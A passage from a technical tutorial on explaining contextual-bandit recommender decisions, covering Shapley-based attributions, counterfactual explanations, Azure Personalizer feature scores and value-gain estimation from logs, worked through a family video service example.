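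| Return from the first junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from the second junction | +5 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The sign determines the turn at the first junction but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally good. At the second junction, a vehicle that turned at random would earn 9 or −1, an average of 4, so the sign adds 5 to the average return.

The prediction shares differ again. The predicted return averages 8.5 over the two junctions. The arrow and the distance each get −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second, because either one shows how far the vehicle still has to go. Reading "10 miles" lowers the predicted return but doesn't make the journey longer.

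SVERL's definition of behaviour treats the vehicle as B. It uses the conditional rule from the previous section, which averages over situations that match the known features, and each arrow always appears with the same distance. For a vehicle that reads only the arrow, the marginal rule would give A's shares. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because a policy's response to a sign that can't exist is hard to interpret. They also prove that the conditional average is the closest to the original policy, by mean squared error, of all policies that use only the known features.

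They considered two other approaches. Retraining the agent without a feature produces a policy that solves a different problem, so studying it may reveal little about the original. Replacing the feature with a blank marker fails unless the agent learned in training what the blank means. But a recommender often has to serve requests with missing features, and its code already fills the gaps in some way. For an operator who wants to know what the service would really do without a feature, that code is a better guide than the average.

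### Why Cartoon rather than another item

A choice is a comparison, so one way to explain it is to attribute the difference between two items' scores to their features, which is called contrastive attribution. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites a 2019 review by Miller, who found that people explain an event by comparing it with something that did not happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?"

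By the linearity axiom, we can calculate a feature's share of the difference between two items' scores by subtracting its share of one score from its share of the other. This works if both items use the same baseline and the same rule for unknown features.

| | Thriller | Cartoon | Thriller minus Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.315 | 0.335 | −0.02 |
| Evening | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Child profile | −0.08 | +0.20 | −0.28 |
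| Recent thriller | +0.315 | −0.035 | +0.35 |
| Predicted reward | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The evening cancels out of the difference. The recent thriller has the smallest share of Cartoon's own prediction but the largest share of the difference. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025), a literature review with a retail prototype, makes the same point about choosing features for a bandit. The most valuable features help identify the best item in a given context, and a feature that merely predicts a high reward may not do that.

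The total of +0.05 favours Thriller, but the service showed Cartoon because the suitability limit ruled Thriller out. Dividing up the predicted rewards therefore cannot explain why Cartoon was chosen over Thriller. The limit left News as Cartoon's only competitor, and Cartoon's lead over News is 0.30. This lead consists of a baseline of 0.095, +0.24 for the child profile, −0.035 for the recent thriller and 0 for the evening, so Cartoon beat News mostly because of the child profile's effect on predicted reward. An operator who compares the chosen item only with the runner-up among permitted items will not see Thriller in the explanation.

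*The Explanation Game* (2019) uses "contrastive" differently, for an attribution that compares one input with reference inputs. Comparing two items still requires such a baseline. The child profile's −0.28 is relative to an average visit, and it would be −0.35 relative to the same visit with an adult profile.

The subtraction can fail with methods that adapt to each explanation, such as SPINRec, which may select different baseline histories for two items shown to the same person. The operator should then treat the gap between the two scores as the model's output and attribute it directly.

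### The probability that the service shows Cartoon

A contrastive attribution explains how far one item's predicted reward exceeds another's, but the policy uses only the order of the items and the limit. A behaviour attribution covers the whole rule the policy uses to choose. It has to explain the probability of choosing an item, because items have no meaningful average. If the service numbers its items 1, 2 and 3, for example, the average of items 1 and 3 is not item 2. Beechey and colleagues found this averaging error in earlier work that applied SHAP directly to an agent's chosen action.

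The family video service shows Thriller when someone recently watched a thriller and no child profile is active. Otherwise it shows Cartoon. Over all visits, the probability of Cartoon is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. For the visit in the example, the values of v(S) are:

| Known features | Probability of Cartoon |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Child profile active | 1 |
| Recent thriller | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

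If only the recent thriller is known, the service shows Cartoon just when a child profile happens to be active, which is 20% of the time. Knowing that it is evening never changes the probability, so the evening's share is zero and only the order of the other two features matters:

- Child profile: ½ × [(1 − 0.76) + (1 − 0.20)] = +0.52
- Recent thriller: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.76) + (1 − 1)] = −0.28

The sum is 0.76 + 0.52 − 0.28 + 0 = 1, as it should be, because the service is certain to show Cartoon on this visit.

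Readers cannot tell from the +0.52 how the child profile affected the choice. Without the limit, the service would show Thriller after every recent thriller, even to a child, and Cartoon on all other visits. The child profile's share of Cartoon's probability would then be zero, although its share of the difference in predicted reward would still be −0.28. In this service, the child profile narrows Thriller's lead but changes the choice only through the limit.

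The shares also depend on how the service handles missing features, as they did for the two vehicles. If it replaces each missing feature with 0, it shows Cartoon when every feature is missing, so the baseline rises to 1. The child profile then gets +0.50 and the recent thriller −0.50. The recent thriller's share nearly doubles in size, even though the service's choices on complete visits stay the same.

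Outcome shares measure how much the information helped the service earn its reward. On the visit with a child profile, they are all zero because SVERL gives unavailable actions a probability of zero and rescales the rest, which leaves only Cartoon in every case. The limit therefore applies even when the child profile is hidden from the policy, so the profile gets no credit for triggering it.

An evening visit with an adult profile and a recent thriller is more informative. The limit allows Thriller, with a predicted reward of 0.75 against 0.35 for Cartoon. If these predictions are correct, the three attributions are:

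| | Thriller's predicted reward | Probability of Thriller | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.315 | 0.24 | 0.446 |
| Evening | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult profile | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.052 |
| Recent thriller | +0.315 | +0.63 | +0.252 |
| Total | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Because the service only chooses between Thriller and Cartoon, each outcome share is the behaviour share times the 0.40 gap between their rewards. If the two items earned the same reward, the recent thriller would still determine the choice but would contribute nothing to the reward, like the sign at the first junction. The outcome column is also the hardest to obtain in practice, because feedback is partial and the service must estimate what the item it didn't choose would have earned.

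Behaviour shares for single visits cannot be averaged into an overall ranking of features. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's shares average to zero over all visits, because each share measures a departure from the average visit. For Cartoon's probability, the child profile's share is +0.52 or +0.12 when a child profile is active, and −0.13 or −0.03 when it isn't, depending on the history. These values average to zero when weighted by how often each case occurs.

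The largest example in the SVERL paper is a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which is near the limit of exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek train a model to predict the shares for every state and action. It can keep learning as the policy changes, which would suit a recommender that updates continually. Its raw shares may not add up to the right total, so Beechey and Şimşek divide any shortfall equally among the features. This correction can credit a feature that has no effect. For example, if the three raw shares for Cartoon fell short by 0.06, the evening would get an extra 0.02 even if it had no effect.

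Even correct shares are easy to misinterpret. The 2023 paper accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi example, then gave a plausible interpretation of the swapped values. Beechey and colleagues corrected this in the later paper and attributed the misreading to a focus on a few terms of the Shapley sum. They advise checking any such interpretation with a further test.

### When the choice is partly random

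Suppose the service explores in 10% of visits by picking uniformly at random from the permitted items. On the visit with a child profile, two items are permitted, so the service shows Cartoon 95% of the time and News 5%. By SVERL's linearity axiom, the shares for the whole policy are 0.9 times those for the usual rule plus 0.1 times those for the random draw.

| Probability of Cartoon | Usual rule | Random draw | Whole policy |
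|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 0.367 | 0.721 |
| Evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Child profile | +0.52 | +0.133 | +0.481 |
| Recent thriller | −0.28 | 0 | −0.252 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The child profile affects even the random draw, because it reduces the number of permitted items from three to two. This accounts for about 0.013 of News's 0.05 probability, and the other 0.037 is the baseline. No feature made News look better than Cartoon, and the child profile raised News's chance only by ruling out another item.

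These shares explain why News had a 5% chance of being shown, but the random draw decided which visits it appeared on. The accurate explanation for a viewer who saw News is that the service was trying it out. The operator can give this explanation only if the log records which choices were random.

In Thompson sampling, chance enters earlier, when the recommender draws weights for each request. The context features do affect the choice, but through the drawn weights rather than the average ones. Consider an evening visit with an adult profile and no recent thriller. Under the average weights, Cartoon scores 0.40 and News 0.35. Suppose the draw for this request gives News an evening weight of 0.27 instead of 0.20 and leaves the other weights at their averages. News then scores 0.42, and the recommender chooses it.

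| News minus Cartoon | Average weights | Drawn weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.095 | −0.06 |
| Evening | 0 | +0.035 |
| Adult profile | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| No recent thriller | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Total | −0.05 | +0.02 |

An explanation based on the average weights would show News losing and the evening playing no part. Under the drawn weights, the evening decided the choice, since News would have lost to Cartoon by 0.05 in the daytime. To explain the choice later, the service must store the drawn weights or the random seed behind them. The explanation applies only to that request, because the next draw may favour Cartoon again. To describe the policy in general, the operator can estimate each item's probability of being chosen over many draws and attribute that probability to the context features.

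For LinUCB, which uses no random sampling, linearity lets an operator attribute the predicted reward and the uncertainty bonus to features separately, then add the results. This distinguishes a feature that raised an item's predicted reward from one that marked a context where the system had little experience with the item.

### Feature scores in Azure Personalizer

Azure Personalizer was a Microsoft cloud service that let other companies add a contextual bandit to their applications. An application sent it context features and a list of possible actions, and received a ranking with a probability for each action. Developers could also request feature scores with every decision, as Microsoft's *Inference Explainability* describes. Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023, and its *Ending Support in 2026* lists 1 October 2026 as the service's scheduled retirement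 date.

In Microsoft's sample response, the service ranks an entertainment article first with a probability of 0.8, ahead of a sports article at 0.15 and a news article at 0.05. It gives three feature scores for the entertainment article:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Profile type | 3.0 |
| Location | −4.3 |
| Profile type and location combined | 12.1 |

Scoring the combination separately is useful because it shows that location counts against the article by itself but strongly in its favour together with this profile type. A Shapley value would have hidden this by dividing the combination's effect between the two features. But the documentation gives no unit or baseline for the scores, so a developer cannot convert 12.1 into a change in reward or probability.

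Microsoft describes a larger positive score as more support for choosing the action, but the sample has no scores for the sports or news article, so a developer can't calculate a contrast. If the scores measure support for one article alone, a feature that favours all three equally would get a high score without affecting the ranking, as the evening does for Cartoon.

Microsoft also warned that large scores can cancel each other out, as with the child profile and the tablet, and advised developers not to send highly correlated features. Requesting the scores made each call significantly slower, which is a serious problem for a service that has to answer before a page loads.

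Exploratory actions do not depend on the feature scores, so Microsoft told developers not to use the scores to explain them. The response includes the selected action and the probabilities, which lets developers identify some exploratory choices. If the selected action does not have the highest probability, the choice was exploratory and the developer should discard the scores. But exploration can also select the action with the highest probability, and the response then looks the same as it would for an ordinary choice. In the family video service with 10% exploration, 5 in every 95 showings of Cartoon on the visit with a child profile would be exploratory.

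## Which change of context would have changed the choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the context that would have led the recommender to choose another item. For the family video visit, it could be "If no child profile had been active, the service would have shown Thriller." A parent couldn't learn this from the child profile's attribution of +0.52 alone.

Many changes would alter a choice, so the method searches for the smallest. Let x be the actual context, π(x) the item the policy chooses there, and d(x, x′) a distance between two contexts. The search solves:

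minimise d(x, x′) over all plausible contexts x′ for which π(x′) ≠ π(x)

If the question is about a particular item b, the condition becomes π(x′) = b. For yes-or-no features, the distance can be the number of changes. For numerical features, a common choice is the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to leave most features unchanged. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) applies the method to the user features of a contextual recommender and adds this sum to the squared distance to keep explanations short enough to understand.

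With three features, we can try every possible change to the visit.

| Features changed | Cartoon | Thriller | Choice | Choice without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.65, over the limit | Cartoon | Thriller |
| Evening | 0.40 | 0.45, over the limit | Cartoon | Thriller |
| Child profile | 0.35 | 0.75 | Thriller | Thriller |
| Recent thriller | 0.65 | 0.20, over the limit | Cartoon | Cartoon |
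| Evening, child profile | 0.15 | 0.55 | Thriller | Thriller |
| Evening, recent thriller | 0.45 | 0.00, over the limit | Cartoon | Cartoon |
| Child profile, recent thriller | 0.40 | 0.30 | Cartoon | Cartoon |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.10 | Cartoon | Cartoon |

Switching off the child profile is the only single change that alters the choice. Without the limit, the only such change would be removing the recent thriller, which would switch the choice from Thriller to Cartoon. The search must therefore run the whole policy, including the limit, because using the reward model alone would identify the wrong change. If the policy explores, the search should compare the most probable item in each context.

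### Necessary and sufficient features

On this visit, the active child profile is sufficient for the choice of Cartoon, because the service shows Cartoon whenever a child profile is active. It is also necessary, because switching it off while the other features stay the same changes the choice. The evening is neither sufficient nor necessary for the choice.

Suppose nobody on the account recently watched a thriller. Two facts are then each sufficient for Cartoon: the child profile puts Thriller over the limit, and the lack of a recent thriller leaves Thriller with too low a score. Neither is necessary, so the smallest counterfactual must change both. The behaviour attribution gives each fact +0.12, even though changing either one alone would have no effect on this visit's choice.

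Some researchers score a feature's importance by counting how often it changes in counterfactuals. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that these counts don't reflect how much each change affects the output. In its example, a model with six inputs outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and either x₂ = 1 or both x₃ and x₄ are 1. All the inputs start at 1, and the counterfactual sets the first five to 0. Counting changes gives each of the five a score of 1/5. Shapley values with the counterfactual as the baseline give 7/12 to x₁, 3/12 to x₂, 1/12 each to x₃ and x₄, and 0 to x₅, which the model ignores.

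In the example, the output falls to 0 if x₁ alone changes, if x₂ and x₃ both change, or if x₂ and x₄ both change, so five changes are more than it needs. Albini and colleagues instead list {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄} as the minimal sets of changes. Those are the smallest sets whose original values keep the output at 1, so they confuse what is sufficient to preserve a decision with what is necessary to change it.

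The theorem still holds. If undoing any one of the changes in a counterfactual restores the original decision, the Shapley values are all equal and match the counts after those are scaled to add up to 1. In the family video example, switching off the child profile gives that feature a score of 1 under both methods. If the counterfactual also changes the evening, counting gives each feature a score of one half, while the Shapley value still gives the child profile a score of 1. In tests on three datasets about credit and income, removing unnecessary changes substantially altered the count-based rankings. The average rank correlation between the rankings before and after removal ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, compared with 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley-based rankings.

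Attributions and counterfactuals can also point to different features when a score is a simple sum. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) gives an example with item features. A shopper weights battery life at 4, comfort at 5 and price at 3, and headphone A scores 4.5, 3 and 3 on these. Its total is 18 + 15 + 9 = 42, and headphone B's is 40. Battery life contributes most to A's total, although A has the worst battery of the three products. The smallest reduction that puts A behind B is in comfort, from 3 to 2.5, because comfort has the largest weight. But A is already less comfortable than B, so comfort cannot be why A beats it.

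Yu's method swaps feature values between two items until their order reverses. For example, swapping prices puts product A behind product B, while swapping comfort puts A behind product C. The explanation therefore depends on the item chosen for comparison, as it does for contrastive attributions. On three sets of Amazon reviews, removing the features this method identified changed the recommendation in 73% to 77% of cases, compared with 50% to 53% for an earlier method based on reductions. But only about 9% of the features it identified matched those users mentioned in their reviews, about the same as for the earlier method.

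### Decisions that combine prediction with optimisation

Some systems predict quantities such as travel times, then use an optimiser to choose among a vast number of combinations, such as all the routes through a city. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, developed counterfactual explanations for systems that work in two steps:

1. A model compares the current context x with past ones and gives each past observation i a weight wᵢ(x). A random forest gives more weight to observations that share leaves of its decision trees with x.
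2. An optimiser picks the decision z with the lowest weighted cost, Σ wᵢ(x) c(z, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the outcome in observation i, such as that day's travel times.

The user supplies an alternative decision, such as the route a delivery company used to take. A relative explanation is a context in which the alternative is at least as good as the system's decision. An absolute explanation is a context in which the alternative is the best possible decision. Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, so the nearest absolute explanation is never closer to the original context than the nearest relative one. There may be no explanation of either kind, because the alternative may be worse than the system's decision in every context.

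In the family video example, News has a relative explanation but no absolute one. With the child profile off, News matches Cartoon's predicted reward of 0.35, but Thriller has 0.75. The service never recommends News, whatever the context. A viewer who received only the relative explanation might switch profiles expecting News and get Thriller.

Forel and colleagues assume that the same decisions are available in every context, but the suitability limit excludes Thriller only when a child profile is active. A search that compared only predicted rewards would return the original visit as the explanation, because Thriller's predicted reward is already higher than Cartoon's there. The search must therefore recheck the limit in every context it tries. Changing the limit itself would be a different kind of counterfactual, about the constraint rather than the context.

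A forest's weights are constant within each leaf and jump at its edges, so the search cannot follow gradients. Forel and colleagues represent the leaves with yes-or-no variables and use integer programming, which guarantees that the explanation is the nearest one. To find an absolute explanation, their algorithm finds the nearest relative explanation and runs the optimiser there. If the optimiser chooses another decision, the algorithm excludes that region and searches again.

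One test of the method used routes across downtown Los Angeles and 1,000 past observations of travel times. At midday, the system chose a northern route. The nearest context in which a southern route was best had the same weather, day and month, but the time was early morning. The search took 63 seconds, which is fast enough for an operator investigating a decision but too slow for an explanation that has to appear with the page.

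### Plausible contexts and adversarial ones

When a neural network makes the predictions, the search can follow gradients, but it may then find adversarial inputs, where a change too small to mean anything alters the decision. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with maps from the video game Warcraft. A network predicts how hard each type of terrain is to cross, and an optimiser finds the easiest path between two corners. The naive search produced maps that looked the same as the originals but led the optimiser to different paths.

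Such inputs exist because small changes add up. Each map has 96 × 96 pixels with three colour values each, or 27,648 numbers. In a linear score with equal-sized weights, shifting every number by 0.001 in the helpful direction has the same effect as shifting a single number by about 28. A search for the nearest input will therefore make small changes to many numbers unless the distance measure or a plausibility condition prevents this.

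CF-OPT avoids the problem by searching a compressed representation of the maps. A variational autoencoder, trained on the same maps as the network, reduces each one to 64 numbers and reconstructs it from them. The search then works as follows:

1. Encode the original map as 64 numbers.
2. Decode the numbers into a map, predict its terrain costs and find the best path.
3. Adjust the numbers to bring the map closer to the original and the path closer to meeting the explanation's condition, giving the condition more weight while the path fails to meet it.
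4. Repeat, keeping the closest map that meets the condition.

The decoded maps tend to look like real maps because the autoencoder was trained on real ones. A penalty also keeps the norm of the 64-number vector near √64 = 8, where the encodings of real maps cluster. The autoencoder's training penalises changes in predicted terrain cost, because a reconstruction could otherwise look right but have a different best path.

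CF-OPT also introduces an ε-explanation, a nearby context in which the original decision is worse than the best one by at least a chosen proportion ε. It needs no specified alternative decision, so it suits a viewer who asks why the service showed Cartoon but has no other item in mind. However, CF-OPT requires continuous features, so a context that includes a profile type or a device needs a different search, such as the one by Forel and colleagues.

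Keeping a counterfactual plausible can conflict with keeping the change small. In the tablet example, the smallest counterfactual leaves an adult profile on the children's tablet, which never occurs. A plausible one changes the device too, so the explanation includes a feature that the reward model doesn't use and that had no effect on the choice.

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, measured the conflict between keeping the changed history plausible and removing few interactions. They define plausibility as the likelihood of the changed history under a statistical model of the training data. On Yelp reviews, requiring the changed history to be at least as likely as the median user's raised the average number of removed interactions from 1.65 to 4.16 and left 14% of cases without an answer.

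They then asked 20 bank-card users to rate how sensible explanations of recommended shops were, from 1 to 6. The explanations removed other shops from each person's card history. Each participant judged about 10 to 20 recommendations. All five versions of the method averaged above 4. The highest-rated version had no plausibility model and only required the recommended shop's score to fall below a threshold. It did significantly better than two versions that used the same threshold with a plausibility model. It also named the fewest shops, about 3.0 on average against 3.4 and 3.5. Participants said they preferred short explanations, so brevity may account for part of the result.

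The winning version also had a serious flaw. In tests on public data, about 30% of counterfactuals that used a score threshold left the item among the top recommendations, because the scores of competing items fell too. People can judge whether an explanation sounds sensible, but not whether the change it describes would have altered the recommendation.

### Displacing a recommendation by editing a history

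Most counterfactual research on recommenders changes the user's history, not features such as the time of day. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, a method that looks for a set of the user's actions whose removal changes the recommendation. In the paper's example, removing *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather* from a user's viewing history changes the recommendation from *The Godfather II* to *Apt Pupil*, though explanations this short are rare.

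*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven methods on six recommenders and three datasets, using 500 sampled users. It tests whether each method can push one item out of the top three or five. For methods that can target the whole list, it also tests whether they can displace every item with a single set of changes. The table gives results for top-five lists from matrix factorisation. LXR trains a network to score the importance of each item in a user's history and removes those that score above 0.5.

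| Data | ACCENT, one item | LXR, one item | LXR, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon fashion | 19%, 0.5 removals | 70%, 1.9 removals | 73%, 2.0 removals |
| MovieLens films | 15%, 1.0 removals | 76%, 10.8 removals | 75%, 18.8 removals |
| Yahoo music | 23%, 0.9 removals | 65%, 2.5 removals | 65%, 5.7 removals |

For one item, the percentage is how often the method displaced it. For the whole list, it is the average share of the five items that the method displaced, so 75% means an average of 3.75 items. The methods ranked similarly on both tasks, but displacing more of a MovieLens list took nearly twice as many removals as displacing one item.

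Success rates mean little without the number of changes. ACCENT displaced the item for only 15% of MovieLens recommendations in this comparison, while *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% for the same method and dataset. That study used a variational autoencoder as the recommender, which may account for part of the gap, but it also allowed up to 50 removals, and ACCENT used 10.4 on average. One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested on a graph-based recommender displaced 93% of MovieLens items, but it changed about 221,000 links between users and films in a dataset with only 575,128, which is too many for the explanation to be useful to a viewer.

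Pairwise explanations give reasons why one item ranks above another. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, adapted LXR to identify history items that support the higher-ranked item but not the lower one. In one example, removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from an invented profile put *Braveheart* above *Alien*. To test the method, they paired each user's top recommendation with a random item from the next nine, then removed the user's history in steps of 10%, starting with the most important items, until the order reversed.

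The best version of Varasteh and colleagues' explainer reversed 77% to 92% of pairs, depending on the data and recommender. Reversals took an average of 21 or 24 removals for MovieLens and 7 to 12 for Yahoo and Pinterest. These averages leave out the pairs that never reversed, and the 10% steps may overstate the smallest change needed. Some reversals may be impossible because one item is much more popular than the other. Popular items also appear in many of the explanations. When the explainer could not use the most popular 15% of items, the share of Yahoo pairs it could reverse with matrix factorisation fell from 87% to 24%. Varasteh and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find these explanations helpful.

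Cahlik and colleagues used a language model to try to make long lists of removed films readable by summarising them. Across seven methods on MovieLens, counterfactuals averaged 10 to 21 removals, and at most 7% needed fewer than three. A typical summary was "comedy and drama films from 1990s". Even with the best combination of methods, only about half of the removed films matched their summary. Their match rate was at most 22 percentage points higher than that of the other films in the history. A summary also describes a different change from the one the method tested. Removing three dozen comedies from the 1990s might not displace a recommended film that disappeared after the removal of twelve particular titles.

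### Acting on a counterfactual

An explanation may depend on a feature that the person can't change, such as their age or the time of day. This is acceptable for understanding the decision, as with the Los Angeles route, but not for advising someone what to do. When the goal is advice, the search should hold such features fixed, although it may then find no answer. If a child cannot switch profiles, no change to the evening or the history will bring up Thriller. The service should then report that no available change would work, which is more useful than a long list of irrelevant edits.

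Černý and colleagues allowed only removals from a person's viewing history, because they thought it unintuitive to explain a recommendation by something the person hadn't watched. This makes the explanation easier to understand but leaves out any influence of missing items, which SPINRec was designed to capture.

Several counterfactuals can be equally small. On an evening visit with an adult profile and a recently watched thriller, the service shows Thriller. Switching to a child profile would change the choice to Cartoon because of the limit. Removing the thriller from the viewing history would also change it to Cartoon, by lowering Thriller's predicted reward. Each is a single change, so distance gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An operator who reports only one explains the choice incompletely, and could pick the one that draws less attention to how the service uses viewing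 history. With so few alternatives, the service can show both.

Retraining can also invalidate a counterfactual before anyone acts on it. Nguyen et al. and Varasteh et al. keep the recommender fixed while they edit its input, so their success rates cover only the immediate effect of an edit. When someone deletes films from their history, the input changes immediately, but the training data for the next version of the model may change too.

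The smallest change is especially fragile because it only just flips the choice. In Yu's example, reducing comfort to 2.5 leaves headphone A only half a point behind B, so a model update that raised A's score by more than that would invalidate the explanation. An ε-explanation requires a larger margin, which gives more protection but may need a larger change. In the family video example, switching off the child profile gives Thriller a lead of 0.40, which small updates would not overturn. Even without retraining, the explanation could still fail if the parent switches profiles a week later, when nobody has recently watched a thriller, because the service will then show Cartoon.

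## What a feature is worth to the policy as a whole

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one visit at a time. An operator deciding whether to keep collecting a feature needs to know how much reward the service would lose, across all visits, if it never had that feature. The operator can measure this loss by comparing two whole policies, one with the feature and one without. Behaviour shares don't measure it, because every feature's shares average to zero.

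Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, call this difference value gain. If v(π) is the average reward per visit under policy π, and π₋τ is the same policy without some component τ, then

g(τ) = v(π) − v(π₋τ)

The component can be a context feature, an item or the exploration rule. In their example, a mobile game offers in-app purchases at several prices, and the $0.99 offer has a value gain of 0.17. This means the game earns 17 cents more per player because the bandit can show that offer. A bar chart on their dashboard shows the value gain of each context feature. Three marketing professionals tried the dashboard in interviews.

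Suppose for now that the family video service has no suitability limit. With all three features, its best policy is to show Thriller if the viewer recently watched a thriller and Cartoon otherwise, which earns 0.434 per visit. Without the thriller history, its best policy is to show Thriller to adult profiles and Cartoon to child profiles. That earns 0.375, so the history has a value gain of 0.059. Removing the evening or the child profile leaves the reward at 0.434, because the best policy with all three features uses only the thriller history.

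### Estimating value gain from logs

Running every reduced policy on live traffic would give many people worse recommendations and leave the main policy with less data. Maher and colleagues instead apply off-policy evaluation to the production policy's logs. Their example of an estimator is the inverse-propensity score:

v̂(π′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π′(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

Here xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the context, item and reward of logged visit i, π is the production policy that generated the log, and π′ is the reduced policy being evaluated. The ratio corrects for the difference in how often the two policies show the item. If the production policy showed an item on a tenth of similar visits and the reduced policy would always show it, each record of that item gets a weight of ten. Records of items that the reduced policy would not show get a weight of zero.

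The weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose the service has its limit back and explores in 10% of visits by picking at random from the permitted items. The operator wants to estimate the reward without the thriller history, in which case the service would show Thriller to every adult profile. Visits with an adult profile and no recent thriller make up 56% of the traffic, and the service currently shows Thriller in only one in 30 of them. A log of 1,000 visits therefore holds about 19 relevant records from this group, each with a weight of 30, so every completed view among them adds 0.03 to the estimate. The standard error is about 0.06, as large as the value gain the operator is trying to measure, and reducing it to 0.005 would take about 140,000 visits.

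Both more exploration and better-placed exploration would help. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) reports a simulation with a catalogue of 10,000 items and a policy that chooses among the ten best. A log of 1,000 visits that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an estimate of the policy's value as 100,000 visits with uniformly random items. However, a concentrated log may omit items that the policy being evaluated would show. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging is the safest choice when nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated. An operator measuring value gain knows more than that, because it can work out the reduced policies in advance and make exploration favour the items those policies would show.

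### Hiding a feature or retraining without it

The definition of value gain doesn't specify how the reduced policy should work without the feature. The operator can keep the trained model and either set the feature to a fixed value or shuffle its values among visits, or can retrain the model without the feature. These three methods give different results for the thriller history when there is no limit.

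| Removal | What the service shows | Reward | Value gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without it | Thriller to adults, Cartoon to children | 0.375 | 0.059 |
| Always fill in 0 | Cartoon on every visit | 0.335 | 0.099 |
| Shuffle its values | Thriller on a random 30% of visits, otherwise Cartoon | 0.329 | 0.105 |

Retraining without the feature shows what the service would lose if it permanently stopped collecting that feature. Replacing the feature's values with 0 shows what the service would lose during an outage, provided its code fills missing values with 0. Shuffling the values measures how heavily the current model relies on the feature, but no real service would run with shuffled values.

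*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) shows how much the results of shuffling and retraining can differ for ordinary predictions. Both methods measure the rise in prediction error when a feature is gone. One of the paper's proofs uses a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and neither has anything to do with the outcome. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling x₁ breaks the link between the two inputs and triples the squared error, so x₁ looks important even though retraining without it would leave the error unchanged.

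The same thing happens with the children's tablet if Cartoon's weights are +1.25 for the child profile and −1.00 for the tablet. Shuffling the tablet feature lowers reward by 0.008 per visit, mostly because some adult profiles appear to be on the tablet and get News in place of Cartoon. Retraining without the tablet feature does not lower reward. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to impossible inputs, such as retired children, and proposes ways to keep the new values consistent with the other features. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) keeps the shuffling but trains a new model on the shuffled data, so that the model can learn to ignore the feature.

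According to Microsoft's *Evaluate feature importances*, Azure Personalizer evaluated features by training and running a copy of the developer's model on logs from a chosen period, ignoring one feature at a time. It scored each feature's effect on reward from 0 to 100. These scores described the policy over the whole period, unlike the scores Personalizer could return with each decision. They were relative, so developers could use them to rank features but not to measure how much reward each one added. Microsoft noted that a feature could score low for harmless reasons, such as being rare, hardly varying, or arriving in the wrong format. If none of these applied, it advised developers to consider removing the feature.

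Removing one feature at a time can also make useful features look worthless. If the service stored the thriller history in two places, removing one copy would have no effect, but removing both would reduce the policy's value by 0.059. Features that carry the same information should therefore be removed together, just as they should share a single attribution.

Retraining on logs can also bias the results, because the production policy used the missing feature to decide what to show. With 10% exploration, most of the adults who saw Thriller had recently watched a thriller. A model retrained without the history would learn from the log that adults finish Thriller 62% of the time, while the true average over all adults is 33.5%. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025) describes a live system whose operators wanted to drop some context features for privacy.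 Refitting the usual reward model without them lowered performance to 94% of the original. A different training method with the same reduced features did only slightly worse than the original, so most of the apparent loss came from how the log was collected. In the family video example, weighting each record by the inverse of its probability removes this bias but adds noise.

Sometimes the measured differences between feature groups are indistinguishable from noise. *RouteRec* (2026) retrained a system that chooses among four recommender agents, leaving out one group of features at a time. The full model had a hit rate of 0.215 and the best variant 0.223. The test had 500 users with one correct item each, so each hit rate has a standard error of about 0.018. The paper rightly draws no strong conclusion about which features matter, though a bar chart of the same results without error bars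 would appear to rank them.

### Features that change which item is best

*Causal Feature Selection Method for Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits in Recommender System* (Zhao and Jiang, 2024) argues that standard feature selection is wrong for bandits because it picks features that correlate with the reward even if they never change which item is best.

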